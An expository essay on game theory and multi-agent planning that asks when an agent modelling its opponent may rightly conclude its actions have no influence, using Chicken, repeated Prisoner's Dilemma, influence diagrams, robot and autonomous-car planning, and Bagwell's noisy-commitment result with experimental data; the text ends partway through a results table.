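# Can an agent that models its opponent's planning conclude that its own actions have no influence?

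## The question and the terms needed to state it

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. In Chicken, a standard example, two drivers, Ruth and Carl, head towards each other on a narrow road, and each must swerve or go straight. Suppose Ruth can reconstruct how Carl plans, and has worked out that he will not swerve. She may then reason that his choice is already settled, that nothing she does will change it, and that her only sensible option is to swerve.

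Sometimes that reasoning is sound. At other times it lets Carl drive straight at her, because he knows she reasons this way. The question is when an agent that can model another's planning is right to conclude that its own actions have no influence on the other, when that conclusion is a mistake, and when drawing it leaves the agent worse off. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. Programs now do a good deal of this modelling. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the vast majority of the reasons language-model agents gave for their moves involved some account of the opponent, though the two models that classified those reasons disagreed about what should count as such an account.

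### Two games

In *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis* (2001), the political scientist Steven Brams gives Chicken the payoffs below. A player's best outcome is 4 and the worst is 1. Ruth's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Carl swerves | Carl goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Ruth goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The numbers only rank the outcomes. Ruth prefers winning to a draw and a draw to backing down alone, but the numbers don't measure how strong those preferences are. Anyone who wants to calculate with probabilities has to treat them as if they did.

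A move is what a player does at one point in the game. A policy is a rule that specifies the player's move for each thing it might observe. If both drivers choose at the same instant, having seen nothing, the difference hardly matters, because a policy just picks one of the two moves. If Carl sees what Ruth does before he chooses, he still has two moves but now has four policies. He can swerve whatever she does, go straight whatever she does, do the same as she does, or do the opposite. Game theorists usually call a policy a "strategy", but they also use that word for a single choice. Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, uses "strategy" only for the single choice and remarks that a complete plan of responses would make the payoff table unduly complicated.

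A best response is the move or policy with the highest payoff for a player, given what the others do. If Carl goes straight, Ruth gets 2 by swerving and 1 by going straight, so she should swerve. If Carl swerves, she gets 3 by swerving and 4 by going straight, so she should go straight. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. When the drivers choose at the same time and do not randomise, Chicken has two equilibria: Ruth swerves while Carl goes straight, or the reverse. Nothing in the table favours one over the other. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, since either driver could raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by going straight.

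Who leads can decide between them. The leader is the player whose choice is fixed first, and the follower is the player who responds to that choice. If Ruth is irrevocably going straight and Carl can see it, his best response is to swerve, and she gets 4 while he gets 2. The classic way to bring this about, which Brams mentions, is for a driver to rip off the steering wheel in full view of the other. This is a commitment, which means fixing one's move or policy so that it will not be revised when the time to act comes. According to *Elements of Game Theory* (2015), a player who is bound in this way and makes it very clear to the opponent will always win against a rational one. The commitment has to be visible, because a driver who removes the wheel in secret gives the other no new reason to swerve.

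The second game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect.

| | Carl cooperates | Carl defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ruth defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is the best response to either move, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. When the players choose at the same time, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. Going first does not help Ruth if Carl then picks his best move, because he will defect whatever she does. It does help if his policy is to copy her move, because she then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore her best response to the copying policy, even though defecting is her best response to either fixed move.

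### The argument

Put in the agent's own voice, the reasoning under examination runs as follows.

1. I have an accurate model of how the other party plans.
2. From that model I can work out what the other party will do.
3. What it will do is settled independently of what I now do.
4. So no move of mine changes it, and I should simply respond to it as best I can.

Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model as a function that takes in part of the observed history of an interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action or its goal. The no-influence conclusion is an agent's belief that none of its available moves would change what its opponent does. Influence here means how far the probabilities of the opponent's later moves would shift if the agent were made to do one thing rather than another.

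An agent that cannot influence its opponent's move may still affect the outcome, so it would be wrong to conclude that nothing it does matters. Suppose Carl has thrown his steering wheel out of the window. Ruth cannot change the path of his car, but she still decides whether they crash, and so whether she gets 2 or 1. In the payoff table, Carl's move picks the column and Ruth's picks the row, and she can still choose the row when she has no influence over the column. Similarly, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ruth's move against an opponent certain to cooperate does not affect what he does, but it decides whether he gets 3 or nothing.

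An agent that concludes it has no influence loses every reason for acting that depends on the opponent's reaction. Threats, promises, punishments and a reputation for stubbornness all work through that reaction, so the agent sees drawbacks but no benefits in them. Ruth might win 4 by tearing off her own steering wheel while Carl is watching and can still turn. If she believes his course is settled, the same act looks like a way of guaranteeing the crash.

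So a good deal hangs on line 3, and lines 1 and 2 do not establish it. Being able to predict something does not make it independent of what one does. Someone who knows the wiring of a coffee machine can foresee every cup it will produce, and what comes out still depends on the button. Ruth's forecast that Carl will go straight could be correct because his wheel is gone. It could equally be correct because he expects her to give way, as she has at every earlier meeting. The forecast is the same in both cases and just as accurate, but in the second a Ruth with a name for holding the road would have met a Carl who swerves. (Whether anything she does in the last few seconds can still turn him is a further matter, and depends on whether he is watching.)

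Line 3 seems natural partly because standard game theory assumes it. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) says the Nash equilibrium keeps the opponent's strategy "frozen and fixed" while a player looks for a better one. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) calls such players opaque, meaning that if one of them switches strategy, the others' choices stay the same. *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bonanno) quotes the philosopher William Harper, who describes causal independence as "part of the idealization built into the normal form", or payoff table. So if an agent looks at such a table and finds that its opponent's move is independent of its own, it has found an assumption the modeller made. That assumption is a fair description of two people writing down their choices in separate rooms, but it may be a poor one of two governments in a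 crisis. Brams objects on these grounds to treating the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a game of Chicken, since the Soviet leadership responded to the American blockade after it was in place, and Washington kept the option of an air strike open in case the blockade failed.

When players choose independently, one player's choice could not have influenced another's. It may still be evidence about the other's choice, as Stalnaker (2016) points out in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*. For example, if two like-minded players choose independently, an onlooker who hears that one cooperated may reasonably think it more likely that the other did too.

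### Where the argument can break

The opponent may respond to what it observes. Halpern and Pass describe two firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain, *r*, and being sued costs a much larger amount, *p*. If neither firm can learn the other's decision before making its own, suing is better by *r* whatever the rival does. But each firm must first discuss the decision with its board, and the discussion leaks with probability *ε*. Suppose a firm expects its rival to cooperate unless it learns of a planned lawsuit, in which case the rival will sue too. Deciding to sue is then worth *r* − *εp* on average, against 0 for cooperating, so the firm should cooperate whenever *εp* is larger than *r*. If *r* is 1, *p* is 20 and *ε* is 0.1, suing loses 1 on average, so changing the rival's probability of suing by only ten percentage points is enough to reverse the decision.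 The calculation depends on the firm's belief about how its rival would react, which could be mistaken.

The opponent may instead have already acted on a prediction of the agent, so its action is in the past but still reflects how the agent chooses. This creates the puzzle known as Newcomb's problem. In Chicken, if Carl predicts Ruth's move perfectly and plays his best response, only two cells of the table can occur: she swerves and he goes straight, or she goes straight and he swerves. If Ruth knows this, she will go straight and get her payoff of 4. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, call this a "paradox of omniscience" because the perfect predictor does worse than the player it predicts. Even if Carl acts first in time, he is the follower, because his choice responds to hers.

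Finally, the agent's model may be wrong, or impossible to complete. Bonanno imagines a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who is sure that her opponent will defect, and would defect even if she cooperated. Her opponent is in fact a computer that receives her choice as input and copies it. Defecting is rational given her beliefs, but with the payoffs above it earns her 1, whereas cooperating would have earned her 3. The computer defects, as she predicted, so the result gives her no reason to doubt her model. Only cooperating, which she regards as pointless, would have exposed the error. Albrecht and Stone describe a related weakness in programs that choose among a fixed list of opponent types. If the true type is missing from the list, the predictions can be wrong, and the program cannot detect the omission from its beliefs about which listed type it faces.

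Even capable systems have trouble building accurate models of their opponents. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested language models on a repeated game of hide-and-seek against simulated opponents whose exact beliefs the researchers could read. In one small test of 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 was far better at using a good opponent model than at building one. It picked the best available action 66.7% of the time when it had to work from the history of play, and 96.3% of the time when the researchers supplied the opponent's actual beliefs.

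Ruth's account of Carl also has a limit that better observation does not remove. If he is modelling her while she models him, her account of him has to include his account of her, which includes her account of him, and so on. Albrecht and Stone note that this recursion takes a lot of computation. Fourny observes that people who learn what someone expects of them may do something else, so a perfect predictor has to find a forecast that stays true after its subject has heard it.

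## Predicting a move and predicting a rule of response

Line 3 of the argument states that the opponent's future actions do not depend on what the agent does now. Agents tend to infer this from a forecast of moves, such as "he will cooperate every time". Such a forecast can be accurate and still leave out most of the opponent's policy, which also covers how he would respond to actions the agent never takes.

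### Ten rounds against tit-for-tat

Ruth and Carl now play the Prisoner's Dilemma ten times, with the same payoffs as before. Carl plays tit-for-tat, so he cooperates in the first round and then copies Ruth's previous move. Ruth has watched him cooperate in all ten rounds of a game with a cooperative partner, so she predicts ten more cooperative moves. If she treats those moves as fixed, she expects to earn 5 a round by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating, for a total of 50.

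She does get 5 in the first round. But Carl copies her defection in the other nine rounds, so she gets 1 in each and finishes with 14. Cooperating throughout would have earned her 30. The best possible total is 32, from cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round, when Carl can no longer respond. Her forecast was correct for a game in which she cooperated, but she used it to decide to defect.

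The surprise in round two may not correct her mistake. Suppose she decides that Carl has turned hostile and will defect from now on. She defects too, and her new forecast is correct in all eight remaining rounds. If she had cooperated from round three on, she would have earned 0 in that round and 3 in each of the next seven, for a total of 27 over all ten rounds.

The mistake is easy to make because line 3 is true within any single round. The players move at the same time, so Ruth's move in round four cannot affect Carl's move in that round, but it completely determines his move in round five.

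The agent needs a model of its opponent that accounts for the agent's own behaviour. *Planning for Interactions among Autonomous Agents*, by Au, Kuter and Nau, uses a model that predicts the opponent's move from the state of the game, including the agent's last move. The agent can then work out where each of its own moves would lead, and the game becomes an ordinary planning problem with uncertain outcomes. One example is an imperfect tit-for-tat player, who cooperates in the first round with probability 0.9 and then copies the agent's last move with probability 0.9. Over ten rounds against this player, steady cooperation scores 27 on average and steady defection scores 17.2.

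Au and colleagues also describe DBS, a program for a version of the repeated game in which one move in ten flips by accident. DBS estimates how likely its opponent is to cooperate after each of the four possible results of the previous round. It plans 60 rounds ahead, makes one move, then repeats the process. In a competition with 165 entrants, seven of the nine versions of DBS finished in the top ten. The only two programs above them had teammates that deliberately lost to them. DBS's success was partly due to a filter that tells accidents from real changes in behaviour, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of modelling one's own influence.

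### A measure of influence

Write *P*(*b* | do(*a*)) for the probability that the opponent's next move is *b* when something outside the situation sets the agent's move to *a*. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Influence is then the largest distance between the opponent's probabilities under any two of the agent's moves, *a* and *a′*:

influence = max over *a*, *a′* of ½ Σ_b | *P*(*b* | do(*a*)) − *P*(*b* | do(*a′*)) |

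This number runs from 0 to 1. If the opponent has only two moves, the number is the change in the probability of either move. Ruth's influence on Carl's next move is 1 when he plays tit-for-tat, and would be 0.8 against the imperfect copier. The firm whose boardroom leaks one time in ten has an influence of 0.1 on its rival.

The "do" matters because observed behaviour can suggest influence where there is none. Suppose half of all drivers always leave a gap and half never do, and people who want to change lanes can tell which is which and merge only in front of drivers who leave gaps. In a recording of this traffic, every merging car has a gap and every car that holds back has none, so merging appears to produce the gap. But the other drivers behave the same regardless of who merges. A car that chose at random would have a gap half the time whether it merged or held back, so its influence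 is 0.

An opponent can respond only to what reaches him. Call that the signal, *s*, which might be a glimpse of a steering wheel, a rumour or a price. If *P*(*s* | *a*) is the chance that move *a* produces signal *s*, and *π*(*b* | *s*) is the chance that the opponent's policy then selects *b*, his response is

*P*(*b* | do(*a*)) = Σ_s *P*(*s* | *a*) *π*(*b* | *s*)

Subtracting the same expression for another move gives the effect of switching between them:

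*P*(*b* | do(*a*)) − *P*(*b* | do(*a′*)) = Σ_s [*P*(*s* | *a*) − *P*(*s* | *a′*)] *π*(*b* | *s*)

Influence is zero when the right-hand side is zero for every *b* and every pair of moves. That can come about in four ways.

- The opponent has already acted. No signal of the agent's move can get to him in time, so the probability of *b* is the same whatever the agent does.
- He has yet to act, but the agent's moves make no difference to the signals he receives. The bracket is then zero for every signal. This is the position of the driver who removes her steering wheel in secret.
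- The signals differ, but his policy ignores them. Since *π*(*b* | *s*) is the same for every *s*, it comes outside the sum, and the brackets add up to zero because each set of probabilities adds up to 1. Carl is in this position once his own wheel is gone, and so, under some conditions, is a follower who gets only a noisy view of the leader's move.
- The differences cancel. Suppose Carl never swerves if he sees Ruth driving slowly, swerves half the time if he sees a medium speed, and always swerves if he sees her driving fast. A steady Ruth shows him a medium speed, and an erratic one is equally likely to look slow or fast. He swerves with probability ½ either way.

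Cancellation requires at least three signals and a numerical coincidence, and a small change in Carl's policy would end it. With two signals, influence is the change in the signal's probability multiplied by the change in the response, so it is zero only if one of these two changes is zero.

Predictability is not on the list, for the reason the coffee machine illustrated. An unpredictable opponent may also not be open to influence. If Carl decides by tossing a coin, Ruth cannot predict him at all, and she has no influence on him. Influence can also be tiny but not zero, as it is for one trader among thousands.

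### Fixing moves or fixing rules

Engineers and economists who study games played over time make this distinction between two kinds of equilibrium. In an open-loop equilibrium, each player sees the starting position and chooses a whole sequence of moves "in a single act", as *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (2024) puts it. Each sequence is a best response to the others. In a closed-loop, or feedback, equilibrium, each player chooses a rule that gives a move for whatever state the game has reached, and each rule is a best response to the other rules from every such state. A player in an open-loop equilibrium treats the others' future moves as given, so the definition already assumes that the player's own actions don't influence those moves.

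A small example shows how much the two kinds of prediction can differ. Firms A and B make the same product. The price is 12 minus the total number of units they sell, and each unit costs 3 to make. Before production starts, A can pay 14 for a machine that cuts its unit cost to zero, and B will see whether A has bought it. A firm with unit cost *c* whose rival makes *q* units maximizes its profit by making (12 − *c* − *q*)/2 units, and its profit is then the square of that output.

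| | B's output | A's output | A's profit before paying for the machine | A's final profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does not buy | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| A buys, B's output stays at 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 6.25 |
| A buys, B responds | 2 | 5 | 25 | 11 |

If A takes B's output as fixed at 3, the machine would add 11.25 to A's profit but cost 14, so A doesn't buy it. B then makes 3 units, as A predicted. This is the only open-loop equilibrium, since A also wouldn't buy the machine if it took B's output as fixed at 2. It would then earn 12.25 without the machine and 11 with it. In the closed-loop equilibrium, A knows that B will cut production on seeing the machine. This makes the machine worth 16 to A, so A buys it and earns 11, while B's profit falls from 9 to 4. A predicts B's output correctly in both equilibria, but it takes account of how its purchase affects B only in the closed-loop one.

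If B couldn't see the machine, the open-loop calculation would be the right one. When players can observe the state, *First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games* (2020) notes that open-loop plans are weak because they do not adjust if the state changes. The firms' example involves no disturbance, but open-loop and closed-loop equilibria generally differ even when everything goes to plan, except in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025) adds that they often differ greatly. It also explains that people still use open-loop solutions because closed-loop equilibria are far harder to compute, except in one mathematically convenient class of games. An engineer may therefore assume that a machine has no influence in order to save computing time, without having judged whether this is true.

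### Diagrams that separate moves from policies

A multi-agent influence diagram represents a game as a network. Circles stand for chance events, squares for decisions and diamonds for payoffs, and an arrow runs into a decision from each thing the player knows when making it. If no chain of arrows leads from Ruth's decision to Carl's, her move cannot affect his, given their policies. If there is a chain, her move may affect his, but Carl's policy could still be one that doesn't depend on the information he gets through it.

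That leaves open where his policy came from. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds a second layer to the diagram, with a node for the policy behind each decision and arrows showing what each player takes into account when choosing a policy. This layer makes it possible to distinguish two kinds of outside intervention. Players learn of a "pre-policy" intervention before they choose their policies, and can adapt to it. A "post-policy" intervention changes a move while everyone's policies stay the same.

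Their example is a worker who hopes to be hired by a firm and is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university reduces a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from turning a hard worker away, but it can see only whether the applicant has a degree. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university, and the firm hires applicants without degrees. The firm may reject any graduate in this equilibrium, which doesn't reduce its payoff because there are no graduates.

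If the worker is forced to go to university and the firm, unaware of this, has a policy of rejecting graduates, the worker pays for the degree, gets no job, and ends up with −1.5 on average. If the firm finds out before it sets its policy, it will realise that a degree no longer carries any information. Hiring an unknown worker gains the firm 0.5 on average and rejecting one loses it 0.5, so it hires, and the worker gets 3.5. Hammond and colleagues calculate the case where the firm knows that a lottery sends half of all workers to university. The firm again hires everyone, and the average worker gets 4.25.

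The signal formula captures only post-policy influence, since it holds *π* fixed. An agent could correctly find that it has no influence of this kind even though its opponent would have adopted another policy had he known the agent's. Hammond and colleagues stress that the two kinds of influence differ in what the players know when they decide, not in the order of play. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the method to interventions that only some players know about, and also uses these diagrams to represent commitment.

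In these diagrams, all the players know the numbers that define the game. Foxabbott, Subramani and colleagues have since extended them to agents that reason about one another's beliefs without starting from shared beliefs, which is closer to the situation of someone reconstructing a stranger's plans.

### Environments that respond to the whole policy

Other parties can know how an agent generally behaves without seeing what it is doing at the moment. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies decisions whose results depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on its act. It introduces the idea with a company that tests a self-driving car by having it drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is. Careful driving would presumably do better, with fewer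 accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so the company puts thousands of careful cars on the road. Drivers then learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting in front of them. Journeys get much longer, and some of the gain in safety disappears.

The experiment was a valid measurement of what a single day's driving does. It measured post-policy influence, because the days were random and other drivers had no chance to adapt. The company then chose a policy based on the result. Bell and colleagues say there are real reports of human drivers bullying timid autonomous cars.

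They also give numbers for a version of Newcomb's problem, which they read as a simple case of the same thing. Let *p* be the probability that the car's policy drives assertively. An assertive act earns 10*p* on average and a timid one earns 5 + 10*p*, so the timid act is better by 5 whatever the policy is. But the policy itself earns 5 + 5*p* on average, which is 10 if the car is always assertive and 5 if it is always timid. Comparing the two acts with the policy held fixed therefore leads to the always timid policy, which earns the least.

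A common kind of learning program makes this comparison by estimating the value of each act and shifting towards whichever looks best. Bell and colleagues prove that, under broad conditions, if such a program settles on a policy, every act the policy selects is best given that policy. They call such a policy ratifiable. In the driving example, the only ratifiable policy is to be timid every time. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) addresses the problem with an agent that evaluates policies more directly and plans for the worst average outcome it considers possible.

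Game theorists could treat the car company as a leader and the other drivers as followers. Bell and colleagues prefer not to, because a follower in that kind of game always picks a best response. Real drivers probably don't reason well about rare disasters such as crashes, and they work from a simplified picture of how the car behaves. Their response still depends on the car's policy, even if it isn't rational.

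### Robots and cars among people

Robotics engineers encountered the no-influence conclusion as a practical problem. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a planner that forecasts where each person in a crowd is going and looks for a safe path between them. Once the crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes a pointless detour, although a person could usually get through.

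Trautman (2013) argued in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that more precise forecasts would not stop robots from freezing, because a robot can freeze even when it knows every pedestrian's path exactly. Many engineers had blamed uncertainty, since forecasts of where people will be get vaguer the further ahead they look, until the possible positions fill the room, and several groups had worked on making them more precise. But people walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, however well their paths are known. They would open one for somebody coming towards them, but a planner that takes their paths as given cannot represent that. In one run, a robot trying to keep out of everyone's way collided with a wall.

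Trautman's alternative was to forecast everyone together, including the robot. The program makes a separate forecast for each person and for the robot, then lowers the probability of any combination of paths that would bring two of them too close at the same moment. In the combinations that remain likely, people and robot bend their paths around each other. The robot finds the most likely combination, takes the first step of its own path, and recalculates.

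In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the cooperative program in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, over 488 runs. A planner that treated people as indifferent to the robot behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the fuller version of the cooperative program. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative program did about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. An operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot on every run, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably affected how the crowd behaved. They tried to keep conditions the same for every program, so the comparison between programs is more reliable than the absolute results.

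The robot's appearance also mattered. It was originally a low machine with a laptop on top, and diners in a thick crowd could hardly see it. The team gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat, and people responded well. People can't make room for a robot they haven't noticed, so the forecast that they would cooperate would have been wrong without something to signal the robot's presence.

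Driving followed a similar course. Autonomous cars traditionally predicted where other drivers would go and planned to stay out of their way, which made them defensive and hard for others to read. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, put the driver's response inside the car's calculation. From examples of human driving they inferred a reward function, a formula for what a driver seems to be trying to achieve. The car uses it to estimate what the driver would do in answer to each of its own possible plans, and then picks the plan with the best result once that answer is included. In symbols, with *x* for the current state, *u*_R for the car's plan, *u*_H for the driver's and *R*_R for the car's reward, the car chooses

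*u*_R* = argmax over *u*_R of *R*_R(*x*, *u*_R, *u*_H*(*x*, *u*_R))

A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle assumes the driver will follow a fixed path whatever the car does. When Sadigh and colleagues compared the two approaches in a lane change, the car using this planner merged behind the driver, while the car that anticipated braking merged in front. At an intersection, the responsive planner had the car back up slightly to get the human to go first, although nobody had programmed that as a signal. A user study suggested that the car could influence real people's driving as intended. In the later paper *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) found responsive planning more efficient than treating the person as a moving obstacle. They also had the car test its model by inching forward to see how the other driver reacted.

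The method makes the car a leader and the other driver a follower, and it depends on that driver noticing the car and responding roughly as the reward function predicts. If the car merges because it predicts that the driver will brake, but the driver is looking at a phone, they could collide. Overestimating the car's influence can be more dangerous than assuming it has none, because an overly cautious car only loses time.

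Engineers are still working on the freezing problem. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) reports that planners which ignore the car's own influence get stuck in dense merging, unprotected left turns and narrow passages. The paper's method makes the forecast depend on the car's plan, which is circular because the car also needs the forecast to choose its plan. *JPPD* (2026) describes what goes wrong when the forecast doesn't depend on the plan. If a robot and a pedestrian are heading for the same gap, a forecast made before planning may predict that the pedestrian will go first, and it won't change even if the robot then chooses a plan that would make the pedestrian wait. *JPPD* avoids this by generating the paths of the robot and the people around it together.

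*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, 2025) makes the same distinction between forecasting road users separately, which cannot show how one affects another, and forecasting them jointly, which can. But joint forecasts can mislead, because a program trained on recorded traffic learns which paths occur together. In the imaginary recording of generous and ungenerous drivers, merging and gaps always occurred together. A car that mistook this correlation for influence would merge in front of drivers who did not intend to let it in.

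A machine's influence on people may not last. In user studies with a drone, a robot arm and an autonomous car, Losey of Virginia Tech and colleagues found that state-of-the-art methods changed people's behavior in the first few interactions, but over time the participants adapted and began to avoid or ignore the machines. A planner that still relied on a model of their early responses would then be using a policy they no longer followed.

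## When a correct forecast makes a player ignore what it sees

A follower may ignore news of the leader's move because he is already sure what the move is. The clearest example is in Kyle Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995), which separates moving first from being seen. Economists had long held that a firm gains by moving first if its rival sees the move. Bagwell found that even slight noise in the follower's view of the move eliminates this advantage.

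In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested the claim on students, using a game very similar to Bagwell's example. The game's payoffs are below in German marks, with the leader's first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The game is a simplified market in which two firms choose how much to produce. S stands for Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied firms that move one after the other, and C for Antoine Cournot, who studied firms that move at the same time. S is a large output for the leader and a small output for the follower, which leaves room for the leader's.

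Ruth moves first and Carl second. Against any fixed move of Carl's, Ruth earns 1.60 more from C than from S. Carl earns 1.60 more by matching Ruth's move than by not matching it, whichever move she makes. If they chose at the same time, Ruth would play C and Carl would match it, so Ruth would get 3.20 and Carl 4.80.

If Carl sees Ruth's move perfectly, he plays S after S and C after C. Ruth then gets 4.80 from S and 3.20 from C, so she plays S. Against a fixed reply, S would earn her 1.60 less than C, but playing S also influences Carl to switch from C to S, which is worth 3.20 to her.

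Now let Carl see only a signal, *s* or *c*, which is wrong with a small probability *e*. Suppose Ruth plans to play S for certain, and Carl knows it. If the signal is *c*, he knows it is wrong and plays S anyway. But if he plays S after either signal, Ruth can switch to C and collect 6.40, so her plan can't be part of an equilibrium.

Suppose instead that Ruth plans to play C, and Carl knows that. He treats any *s* as an error and always plays C. Ruth would get only 1.60 from S, compared with 3.20 from C, so she plays C. This is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Bagwell's theorem extends this result to a wide class of games. If every move can produce every signal, and the follower always has a single best reply, the noisy game has exactly the same equilibria without randomisation as the game in which both players move at once.

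Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows where the certainty enters. If Carl starts with probability *p* that Ruth plays S, then after seeing *c* his probability is

*P*(S | *c*) = *pe* / [*pe* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)]

With *p* = 1, this equals 1 for every *e* above zero and is undefined (0/0) at *e* = 0. If observation is error-free, a follower who was sure of S and then sees C has to abandon his forecast. He can keep it if even one observation in a million is wrong, because he can treat C as an error. The leader's advantage therefore disappears as soon as there is any noise, instead of shrinking gradually as the noise grows.

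In this equilibrium Ruth would be right to conclude that she has no influence, because Carl's policy ignores his signals. Carl also does well by not responding, getting 4.80 instead of the 2.40 he would get if he could see her clearly.

### An equilibrium that keeps some doubt

The theorem covers only equilibria in which each player's policy picks a definite move. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that Bagwell's claim depends crucially on this restriction. The game he analysed also has a mixed equilibrium, meaning one with random choices, which they call the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. It is close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small.

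To find it, let *x* be the probability that Carl plays S after the signal *s*, and *y* the probability that he plays S after *c*. As there are only two signals, Ruth's influence on him is the change in the signal's probability, 1 − 2*e*, multiplied by the change in his response:

influence = (1 − 2*e*)(*x* − *y*)

Each unit of influence is worth 3.20 to Ruth, and she gives up 1.60 by playing S. She will randomise only if both moves give her the same payoff, so her influence must be exactly 1.60/3.20, or one half. If it were less than half, she would always play C. If it were more, she would always play S, and Carl would then be certain of S and ignore the signal, leaving her with no influence.

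Carl always plays S after *s*, so *x* = 1. After *c* he must be indifferent between S and C, which happens when Ruth is equally likely to have played either. That requires *pe* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*), so Ruth plays S with probability *p* = 1 − *e*. Setting her influence to one half then gives *y* = (1 − 4*e*)/(2 − 4*e*).

| | *e* = 0.01 | *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the leader plays S | 0.99 | 0.90 |
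| Probability that the follower plays S after *s* | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that the follower plays S after *c* | 0.49 | 0.375 |
| Leader's influence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leader's average payoff | 4.78 | 4.60 |

When the signal is wrong 1 per cent of the time, about 9,900 of 10,000 leaders play S, and the signal wrongly shows 99 of them as *c*. The other 100 play C, and the signal correctly shows 99 of those as *c*. A follower who sees *c* is therefore as likely to be seeing an error as a real C. Leaders who deviate one time in a hundred thus give followers enough reason to heed the signal, and the leaders' average payoff is 0.02 below the 4.80 they would get with perfect observation.

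This works up to an error rate of one quarter. Beyond that, even a follower who always copies the signal gives the leader an influence of less than one half. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's example and found the same limit. A signal that is wrong at least three quarters of the time also works, because the follower can reverse it. At 1 per cent noise, Turocy also found a third equilibrium, in which the leader rarely plays S. With Huck and Müller's payoffs, she plays it with probability *e*, and her average payoff is barely above 3.20.

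The leader can therefore keep nearly all of her advantage in one equilibrium or lose nearly all of it in another, and predicting which one occurs requires a further assumption. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) proved that the favourable kind of equilibrium exists in almost all two-stage games with leaders and followers. When the noise is small, these games have an equilibrium close to at least one outcome that rational players could reach under perfect observation. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of how players settle on one equilibrium among several, which selects the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium in this game.

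Oechssler and Schlag reached a less favourable answer in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997), which compares several processes by which a population might learn to play the game. Only one process, in which players continuously adjust towards their best response, always leads to the Stackelberg outcome. The others can end at C,C, and in typical cases C,C is the only long-run result even as the noise vanishes. The mixed equilibrium is hard to learn because neither player has a reason to choose in exactly the right proportions.

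### What students did

Huck and Müller ran their test at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. The main sessions had 120 economics students, split evenly across three treatments, with 20 leaders and 20 followers in each. The signal was always correct in one treatment, wrong 1 per cent of the time in another and wrong 10 per cent of the time in the third. Students kept their roles for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice, so they couldn't build a reputation with any one opponent.

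In the noisy treatments, the leader wrote a move on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope. She then drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn, and the number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true move or the wrong one on the outside. The follower chose a reply before opening the envelope. Play at 10 per cent noise still seemed to be changing in the fifth round, so Huck and Müller ran another session with 22 new students and ten rounds.

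The table gives the number of leaders who chose S.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise (20 leaders) | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 | | | | | |
| 1% noise (20 leaders) | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 | | | | | |
| 10% noise (20 leaders) | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 | | | | | |
| 10% noise, follow-up (11 leaders) | 3 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

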